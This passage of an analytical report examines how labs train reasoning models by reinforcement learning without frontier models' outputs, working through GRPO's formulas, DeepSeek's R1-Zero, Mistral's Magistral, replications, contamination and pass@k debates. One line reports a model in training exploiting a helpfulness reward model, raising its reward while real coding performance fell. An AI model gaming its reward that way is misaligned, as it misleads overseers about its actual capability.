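If this view is right, the amount of frontier model text a lab collects should be a poor guide to how good its models are. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had collected almost four times as much as Moonshot, yet in July Lambert ranked Moonshot's models higher. He ranked Zhipu, which the February report didn't mention, level with Moonshot. These rankings fit the view only loosely, because the labs also differ in compute and skill and nobody knows how much collection went undetected.

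If this view is right, a model that starts from frontier traces should at first do much better in controlled experiments than one that starts from its own correct attempts. The gap should narrow as both go through more reinforcement learning, and it should be widest in fields that are new to the lab. If the gap stayed wide no matter how much compute the second model received, the frontier outputs would be supplying something the lab couldn't produce itself.

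On this view, followers should also keep improving while a leader pauses, at least up to levels the leader has already shown to be possible. The view doesn't settle whether they would go further. Lambert thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, so followers that matched the leader without its outputs might still slow down afterward.

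## Reasoning from reinforcement learning alone in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples, is the best-known evidence that a fast follower can train a reasoning model without a frontier model's solutions. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during training, close to the score of an early version of OpenAI's o1. How far this result applies to other followers depends on what the method requires of the base model and on whether other labs can reproduce it.

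### How GRPO turns attempts into an update

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is about a year older than R1-Zero. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for a small model that specialised in mathematics. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
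3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A.
4. The code adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable, within limits.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages of the two right answers add up to 3.46 and those of the six wrong ones to −3.46, so training moves probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces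 the mistake along with the correction.

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If only one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is +3.87, while each of the fifteen wrong ones gets −0.26.

The limits in the fourth step come from the formula that the training code maximises. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it in this form, averaged over many questions:

(1/G) Σᵢ { min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢ }

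Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current model, divided by its probability under the copy of the model that generated it. Before any update, ρᵢ is 1. The clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, a right answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes 1.73 to the sum at first and 2.08 once its probability has risen by a fifth. Beyond that point its contribution stops growing, so it no longer pushes the probability higher. A wrong answer likewise stops affecting the update once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

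Clipping is needed because labs make several updates from one batch of answers. When DeepSeek trained a smaller version of R1-Zero, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, it generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them across 16 updates. By the last update, the model had changed slightly since generating the answers, so they were a less reliable guide to how it should change next.

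The last term, βDᵢ, penalises drift. It compares the probability p of an answer under the model in training with its probability f under a reference copy:

D = f/p − log(f/p) − 1

D is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. If training has doubled an answer's probability, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. In the Qwen run β was only 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0002. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the final model could be very different from the starting one.

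GRPO is a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that uses less compute and memory. PPO also compares each attempt with the model's expected performance, but it estimates that performance with a second network, called a value model or critic. The lab has to train this network and keep it in memory, and it is usually about as big as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it estimates expected performance from the other answers in the group.

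DeepSeek gives another reason to avoid a critic. A critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, but a long chain of reasoning may later contradict its own beginning. Still, DeepSeek found that a tuned PPO came close to GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, though PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting. GRPO's advantage is mainly that it needs less compute, which matters most to labs that are short of chips.

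The first results were modest. Shao and colleagues raised their model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, and that model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which R1-Zero skipped.

### When a group teaches nothing

The formula shows why a group with no right answer teaches nothing: every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when every answer is right. For a question that the model solves with probability p, the chance that sixteen attempts include at least one right and one wrong answer is

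1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Model's success rate on the question | Chance of a useful group, 16 attempts | Chance of a useful group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

At low success rates, a question that is ten times harder gives the model something to learn from roughly a tenth as often. A lab can compensate by sampling more, as long as the model can sometimes solve the question. For an even chance of at least one success, it would need 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and 693 at 0.1%.

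A lab can move a model out of the top rows of the table by fine-tuning it on a leader's worked solutions or by starting it on easier problems. Whether easier problems are enough depends on how good the base model is.

### What DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, and what came out

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek put every question into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with each part in its own tags. The template did not tell the model to check its work or suggest any problem-solving strategy, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

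R1-Zero's rewards came only from automatic checks of the answer and the format. DeepSeek avoided scoring answers with another neural network because a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek later saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, whose reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

DeepSeek's main measure was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on an average attempt. The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a final score of 71.0%. The revised version, from around the time *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, reports 77.9%. The difference is only about two of the 30 questions across the two AIME papers, but it moves R1-Zero from below to above a September 2024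 version of o1, which scored 74.4%. R1-Zero scored 86.7% when it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer.

Leaders and followers have both released several generations of models since these scores were published, and a high-school contest no longer separates the best of them. By 2026 the comparisons that mattered used much harder tests, such as CritPt's research-level physics problems. R1-Zero is evidence that reinforcement learning on a good base model could roughly match a leader's model from a few months before, but it can't show how far the same method would go towards the frontier of 2026.

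The AIME 2024 questions may have been in the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024, after the contest took place. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, discarding about six million texts in mathematics alone, but concedes that this filter can't catch paraphrases. China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, CNMO, is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the lab's ordinary chat model built on the same base. Memorised questions therefore can't account for most of the gain.

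R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one passage DeepSeek published, an intermediate version's output breaks off in the middle of some algebra, mentions an "aha moment" and begins again. DeepSeek had not trained the model on examples of such behaviour after pre-training, but the pre-training text included some writing by other AI models and may have contained such examples.

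The base model's starting level helps explain why the method worked. The model already solved about 55% of the problems on the hardest of the five levels of MATH, and training raised this to about 90%. At a success rate of 55%, nearly every group of sixteen answers contains both right and wrong ones. Even a question with the AIME starting rate of 15.6% would produce at least one right answer in sixteen attempts 93% of the time. Some AIME questions must have been far harder for the base model, but DeepSeek was mostly training on questions with success rates in the middle of the table above. A lab with a much weaker base model would make more of its attempts on questions with the low success rates at the top of the table.

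The final R1-Zero run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes pre-training the base model and the experiments that led to the recipe. Still, a follower that already has a strong base model could easily afford a run of this size.

### What the later stages added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 for people to use and trained it in more stages. Another lab's reasoning traces could most easily have entered R1's training through the few thousand cold-start examples, so those examples deserve the closest look.

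DeepSeek's revised paper is more specific than its preprint about where these examples came from. The preprint lists several sources, including readable versions of R1-Zero's outputs, corrections by human annotators, and "directly prompting models" for detailed answers with reflection and verification. It doesn't name the models. According to the revised paper, DeepSeek sampled several traces per question from R1-Zero, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model then used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

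On this account, the reasoning came from R1-Zero and much of the style came from people. It is the lab's own account, but the scores in *DeepSeek-R1* make it possible to judge how much depends on it. All three models in this comparison share a base:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
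| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero did about as well as R1, or better, in mathematics and science. So the cold-start data wasn't responsible for R1's ability in these subjects, whatever that data contained. If that ability came from OpenAI's text, the text must have come in through the base model.

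In programming, by contrast, R1 did far better than R1-Zero, and the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 17% to 34% over a series of checkpoints. Some of this improvement could have come from the fine-tuning examples, but R1 also received more reinforcement learning, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The later stages also restored the ability to follow instructions, which R1-Zero largely lacked, so a lab that wants to sell a model needs further training even if R1-Zero already reasons well.

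### Mistral's Magistral and other replications

One lab's report about its own training would be weak evidence, particularly from a lab accused of copying. *Magistral* (2025), published in June by the French lab Mistral, describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without traces from any other reasoning model. Mistral used a modified GRPO without the drift penalty, reasoning that the model drifts a long way regardless and that keeping a reference copy uses compute.

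Magistral Medium's score rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024, from 21.2% to 64.9% on AIME 2025, from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, and from 59.6% to 70.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. These gains resemble R1-Zero's, although the lab and the model were different. Magistral Medium still trailed R1 on most of the tests they shared, despite coming out five months later.

Mistral's model is a less pure case of reinforcement learning alone than R1-Zero, because Mistral started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, an already fine-tuned assistant, rather than a base model. The result shows that reinforcement learning can add reasoning to a finished assistant, but it doesn't rule out that the assistant had already learned something from other labs' text.

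Mistral's choice of problems shows how a lab without a stronger teacher model can limit groups of answers that provide no training signal. It started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept the 501,000 that were complete and had answers a program could check. An older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral discarded the problems that the model never solved or solved too often. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model was better than Mistral Large 2, so Mistral had it attempt the whole original collection again. It occasionally solved some problems that Mistral Large 2 never had, and Mistral returned these to the set. The final set had 38,000 problems.

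Mistral repeated the idea during the main run, adding harder problems and removing solved ones as the model improved, so the model was always working on questions it could sometimes answer. This is a practical alternative to using a leading lab's worked solutions, but it takes extra compute, and the model must still solve some problems early on.

Mistral tried giving partial credit, rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they passed, so that attempts in a group could earn different rewards even if they all failed. Training went faster and wasted about a third as much data, but the final LiveCodeBench score was two points lower. Mistral suspects that partial credit sometimes rewards solutions that are simply wrong.

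DeepSeek had concluded that smaller models do better by imitating a strong model than by learning through reinforcement. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024 by reinforcement learning alone, well below a version that copied R1. Mistral got a different result with its 24-billion-parameter model:

| Training of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
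|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's traces | 65.4% | 55.6% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 62.8% | 55.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone roughly matched imitating a larger model's traces in mathematics but did worse in programming. Combining the two worked best throughout. The traces came from Mistral's own Magistral Medium, so a lab can get this benefit from an in-house teacher model. Mistral took some of the questions from two open datasets, OpenThoughts and OpenR1, but Magistral Medium wrote the answers.

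Mistral also found that the skills carry over between subjects. Training a 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training it only on programming raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%. So a follower doesn't need checkable questions in every field where it wants its model to reason better.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) is the easiest replication to check because it released its code, settings, training data and model weights. It started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used and beat DeepSeek's results on all three tests it reports, scoring 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on a 500-problem version of MATH and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. It used a tenth as many training steps. This suggests that DeepSeek's poor result with the small model came partly from its training recipe and may not show a limit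 on what reinforcement learning can do.

Open-Reasoner-Zero replaced GRPO with ordinary PPO, which uses a critic, and trained with simple rule-based rewards and no drift penalty. It changed the parameter whose setting had hurt PPO in DeepSeek's comparison to 1, which DeepSeek had also found to work. At that value, the method compares the final reward with the critic's prediction and ignores the critic's guesses about later steps. R1-Zero's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular formula, which makes it harder for a leader to keep the method from followers.

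*Ring-Zero* (2026) has since extended the approach to a model with a trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

### Are the longer answers a side effect of the formula?

DeepSeek presents the increasing length of R1-Zero's answers during training as a sign that the model learned to spend more time on hard problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO, the training algorithm, may have caused part of the increase.

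The formula given earlier treats each answer as a unit. GRPO is also written token by token, and in that version the code divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long and 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that the effect is reversed for right answers, because a short right answer gets a larger reward per token than a long one. Training should therefore tend to make wrong answers longer and right answers shorter.

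The critics also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it changes how much different questions count. With sixteen attempts per question and no such division, the absolute advantages on a question with one correct attempt add up to 23% of those on a question with eight. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 48%. Questions the model nearly always answers correctly gain weight in the same way. The formula therefore weights questions in a way nobody chose deliberately, though this isn't obviously harmful to a lab trying to learn from rare successes.

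The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the new advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, with a corrected length normalisation so that a wrong answer's penalty is no longer diluted when the answer is longer. One way to correct the normalisation is to divide by a fixed maximum length instead of the answer's own length.

*RL in Name Only?* gives the objection some experimental support. It compares two versions of a simpler training method, and the version that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. This is the expected result if mild penalties for long wrong answers were part of the cause.

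Mistral's run suggests that they aren't the whole cause. Mistral changed the formula to divide by the total length of all the answers in a group, which gives every token in the group the same weight. Its model's answers still grew, and Mistral had to raise the length it allowed without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Mistral also tested different ways of normalising the advantage, including none, and found no significant effect on scores or length. Open-Reasoner-Zero can't resolve the question, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* lists its code among the PPO programs with the same length bias.

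Evidence also suggests that the extra length is useful. When Mistral made small changes to a trained model's weights, the versions that wrote longer answers earned more reward, and each doubling of length raised the reward by roughly the same amount. DeepSeek found that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens to reach correct answers on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Using a similar number of tokens on many short answers doesn't have the same effect. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

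The objection matters more for interpreting R1-Zero's behaviour than for judging how capable it was. Its responses probably included some padding that a better formula would have removed, but a program marked the final answers, so padding would not have turned wrong answers into correct ones.

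## Whether the base models had already learned from frontier models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions from other models, but its base model had learned from some text written by OpenAI's models. If the base model learned to reason from that text, reinforcement learning may only have brought out that ability, and R1-Zero would owe it to frontier outputs. This objection would succeed only if reinforcement learning worked mainly by bringing out what a base model can already do, and if the base model owed those abilities more to text from frontier models than to the mathematics and code that people publish.

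### What went into DeepSeek's base model

*DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concedes that the base model may have learned from those answers indirectly. It says that it added no synthetic data, text that a model generates for training. It also denies including OpenAI text on purpose, but that denial refers to the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, when labs tend to use their best material. The paper adds that the mathematics and code pages exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. DeepSeek doesn't say who wrote these, and many may be ordinary human solutions.

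According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers likewise told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had taken in whatever AI-generated text was on the web. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found this as convincing as anything that could appear in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe probably works without OpenAI's examples. The strength of that argument depends on the base models used in the replications, and many of those came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which has its own problems.

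Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account, because the lab hasn't published the training text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the same paragraph about web pages and e-books, but gives DeepSeek no points for disclosing how it acquires data or for identifying its public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources. It does give DeepSeek credit for explaining the synthetic data behind R1. The report also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that mentions proprietary datasets from outside providers, which don't appear in that paragraph. The page describes DeepSeek's models in general, so V3-Base may not have used those datasets.

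*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a researcher whose critique of the R1 study appeared in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint. The study's 83-page supplement gives the number of mathematics and coding problems but not where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them. The post compares this to a chemistry experiment with unnamed reagents.

The dates are better evidence than DeepSeek's assurances. The July 2024 cutoff is two months before OpenAI released o1. Anyone can roughly test the cutoff by asking the published model about later events. If it is right, the OpenAI answers on those web pages came from GPT-4o and older models, which don't write long reasoning traces and weren't good at contest mathematics. The base model could have learned from GPT-4o's answers to lay out solutions in steps, or which methods suit which problems. But it is unlikely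 to have learned to solve AIME problems from them, because GPT-4o gets more than 90% of those problems wrong.

Like the Chinese olympiad scores, the 2025 AIME results are evidence that R1's performance does not come from memorised questions. The exam took place after DeepSeek released R1, which solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

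Ordinary GPT-4 answers might still have mattered a lot if reinforcement learning can only select from what the base model already produces. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes reinforcement learning roughly that way in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, saying that if the right answer is among a base model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one.

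Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Take an imaginary test with only two problems:

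| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model eight times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has lost problem B altogether.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests. Most of the mathematics models they tested came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied GRPO to Qwen and Llama base models. On six mathematics tests, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

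With many attempts per problem (large k), a model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model solved 25 grade-school problems less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them it produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. It did the same for five of six hard AIME problems. The researchers also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. They used only two AIME problems for this check, so it adds little evidence.

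The comparison with distillation supports the dependence view. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's small base model for mathematics, with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. The distilled model stayed well ahead of the base model as k, the number of attempts per problem, rose. They concluded that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that the student lacked, whereas reinforcement learning, as labs currently practise it, does not.

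But the teacher was R1, whose reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning on a much bigger base model. So a follower with a strong large model can teach its small models new reasoning patterns without outputs from another lab's models. Yue and colleagues also didn't give the two methods equal amounts of training, and DeepSeek's distilled models had learned from 800,000 examples. The finding is more worrying for a follower whose best model is as large as it can afford, because it has no bigger model of its own to learn from.

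The study also leaves open whether a model would eventually outperform its base model with more training. When the researchers raised the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it got, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. This contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen abilities a model already has. It doesn't show that a follower can do without a teacher model, because DeepSeek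 had made the starting model by distilling R1.

The choice of problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Mistral did something similar, adding harder problems as Magistral improved.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its experiments use artificial reasoning problems, so the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. It could also build only on types of material that the model had seen at least a little of in pre-training.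 If real models behave the same way, the limit Yue and colleagues found could apply to the runs they tested but not to reinforcement learning in general.

The word "sharpen" can also make the gain sound smaller than it is. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but sampling from the base model would almost never have produced a complete solution.

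### Qwen's head start

Reinforcement learning improves some base models more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two models of about three billion parameters, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Both received the same training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did.

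The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the examples, so this is a small demonstration that a frontier model's text can help a weak base model. However, examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, which suggests that Llama needed the habits more than Claude's mathematical ability. Llama also caught up after further pre-training on mathematical web text that the researchers had filtered for the same habits, a step a follower could take without Claude.

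DeepSeek-V3-Base also seems to have had some of these habits. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found passages of self-reflection in the model's answers before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's "aha moment" probably wasn't a wholly new behaviour. This fits DeepSeek's remark about reasoning traces in the pre-training text, but it doesn't show whether models or people wrote those traces, since people on mathematics forums also change their minds halfway through a solution.

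Experiments with meaningless rewards raise a harder problem for the replications. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on a 500-problem version of MATH:

| Reward | Gain on MATH, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |

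A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Training seems instead to have amplified the model's habit of reasoning by writing computer code without running it, which usually helps this model. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to more than 90%. The same false rewards often didn't improve Llama models or Olmo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

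This makes some early replications much less impressive. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes one in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used only 8,000 problems to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 52.4% to 77.2%. That gain of about 25 points is only slightly larger than the gain from random rewards.

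Qwen2.5 may also have memorised part of the MATH test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It reproduced none of the questions from a test released after Qwen2.5. In training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement.

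Memorisation would distort Yue and colleagues' results too, because a base model that has partly memorised an answer will eventually produce it given enough attempts. Their coding results are less vulnerable to this, because they used 279 programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, most of which were published after Qwen2.5 was released. On these problems too, the base models overtook the trained models as the number of attempts increased.

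For mathematics, the 2025 AIME is a better guide than MATH because it took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) introduces a set of training problems filtered to remove overlap with common tests. It also compares several models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 base models, including Oat-Zero, which comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

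| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| trained by *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 15.6% | 14.4% |
| trained on DeepMath problems | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| trained by SimpleRL-Zoo's method | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| Oat-Zero | 32.7% | 11.7% |
| trained on DeepMath problems | 34.2% | 23.5% |

Oat-Zero gained more than 21 points on the 2024 contest but only seven on the 2025 one. The base model may have seen some of the 2024 questions, though the 2025 contest may simply have been harder. Even so, every run at least doubled its base model's score on questions the base model can't have seen. Contamination exaggerates the effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen models but doesn't account for all of it.

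### Older and fully open base models

DeepSeek ran the most direct test of the objection. It applied about 10,000 updates of R1-Zero-style training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, the month before o1 came out. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, while Alibaba's fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B solved 7.9% and 4.6%.

The base model can't have been trained on o1's outputs, and it was released about six months before the 2025 contest. After reinforcement learning, it scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024 as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Even if its training data included GPT-4 text, reinforcement learning made it much better at contest mathematics than the models that probably wrote that text.

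DeepSeek goes too far when it says this choice of base model ensures no exposure to reasoning traces. GPT-4 had been writing step-by-step solutions since 2023, and people posted many of them online. Alibaba also included mathematical text from its own Qwen2 models in the training data. The run rules out dependence on o1's style of reasoning, but earlier frontier models may still have helped.

The run also doesn't show how far a follower could get from such a base. Its model scored 22%, far below R1-Zero's 78% and the 55.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached after training on R1's outputs. Early on, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, without meaningful gains on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek blames their size and moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B did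 improve, though it is no bigger than the smaller of the two, so its earlier training on mathematics probably mattered too, unless DeepSeek's training method had improved in the meantime.

Olmo 3's developers publish its training data along with the model, which allows a different kind of test. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model so that researchers could study how the base model's data affect the result. However, the base model's mid-training, a stage of selected data between general pre-training and fine-tuning, includes reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. A good score from RL-Zero is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to reason without frontier outputs. Researchers can remove those traces, repeat the later stages and measure the difference, which nobody outside DeepSeek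 can do with V3-Base.

To exclude GPT-4 text as well, a lab would have to repeat R1-Zero's training on a large model pre-trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or on newer text filtered far more reliably than current detectors allow. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on V3-Base, according to Scientific American, so a follower could afford the experiment. But the lab would have little commercial reason to run it, since the model would know nothing about recent events and the lab can already crawl the newer text for free.

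## What the followers' own later methods can replace

Since R1, Chinese labs have published many training methods of their own. Most save compute or keep long training runs from failing. A few provide a teacher, as frontier outputs do. Saving compute matters too, because a lab with no outside teacher can still collect correct solutions from its own model if it has the compute for enough attempts.

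### Cheaper and steadier reinforcement learning

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt to replicate DeepSeek's result by applying ordinary GRPO to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored only 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek's had scored 47%. After the team made several changes to the method, the model scored 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

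The biggest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dropping groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, from which the model learns nothing. DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, getting a mixed group takes about 108 attempts on average, and at 0.1% about 1,000. The method stops useless groups from diluting an update, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to learn from very hard questions. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the additional sampling uses more compute. The DAPO team found that training still reached the same score sooner.

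DAPO also loosens the clipping that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Under GRPO the model's answers soon became nearly identical, which the team attributed to this asymmetry. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which would let a rare but useful token climb from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22 if the limits held exactly. This change added two points, and better handling of answers that exceed the length limit added nine. These gains are rough estimates because the team tested the changes in only one order, on one contest and one base model.

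Alibaba's Qwen team worked on stability. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token activates only some of the model's subnetworks, called experts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that each update changed about 10% of the experts that a 30-billion-parameter model activated for the same answer. The token-by-token version of GRPO weights each token by its new probability divided by its old one. When the experts change, these ratios swing widely, and training can collapse beyond recovery. The team's method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer y, where |y| is its number of tokens:

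s = (p_new(y) / p_old(y))^(1/|y|)

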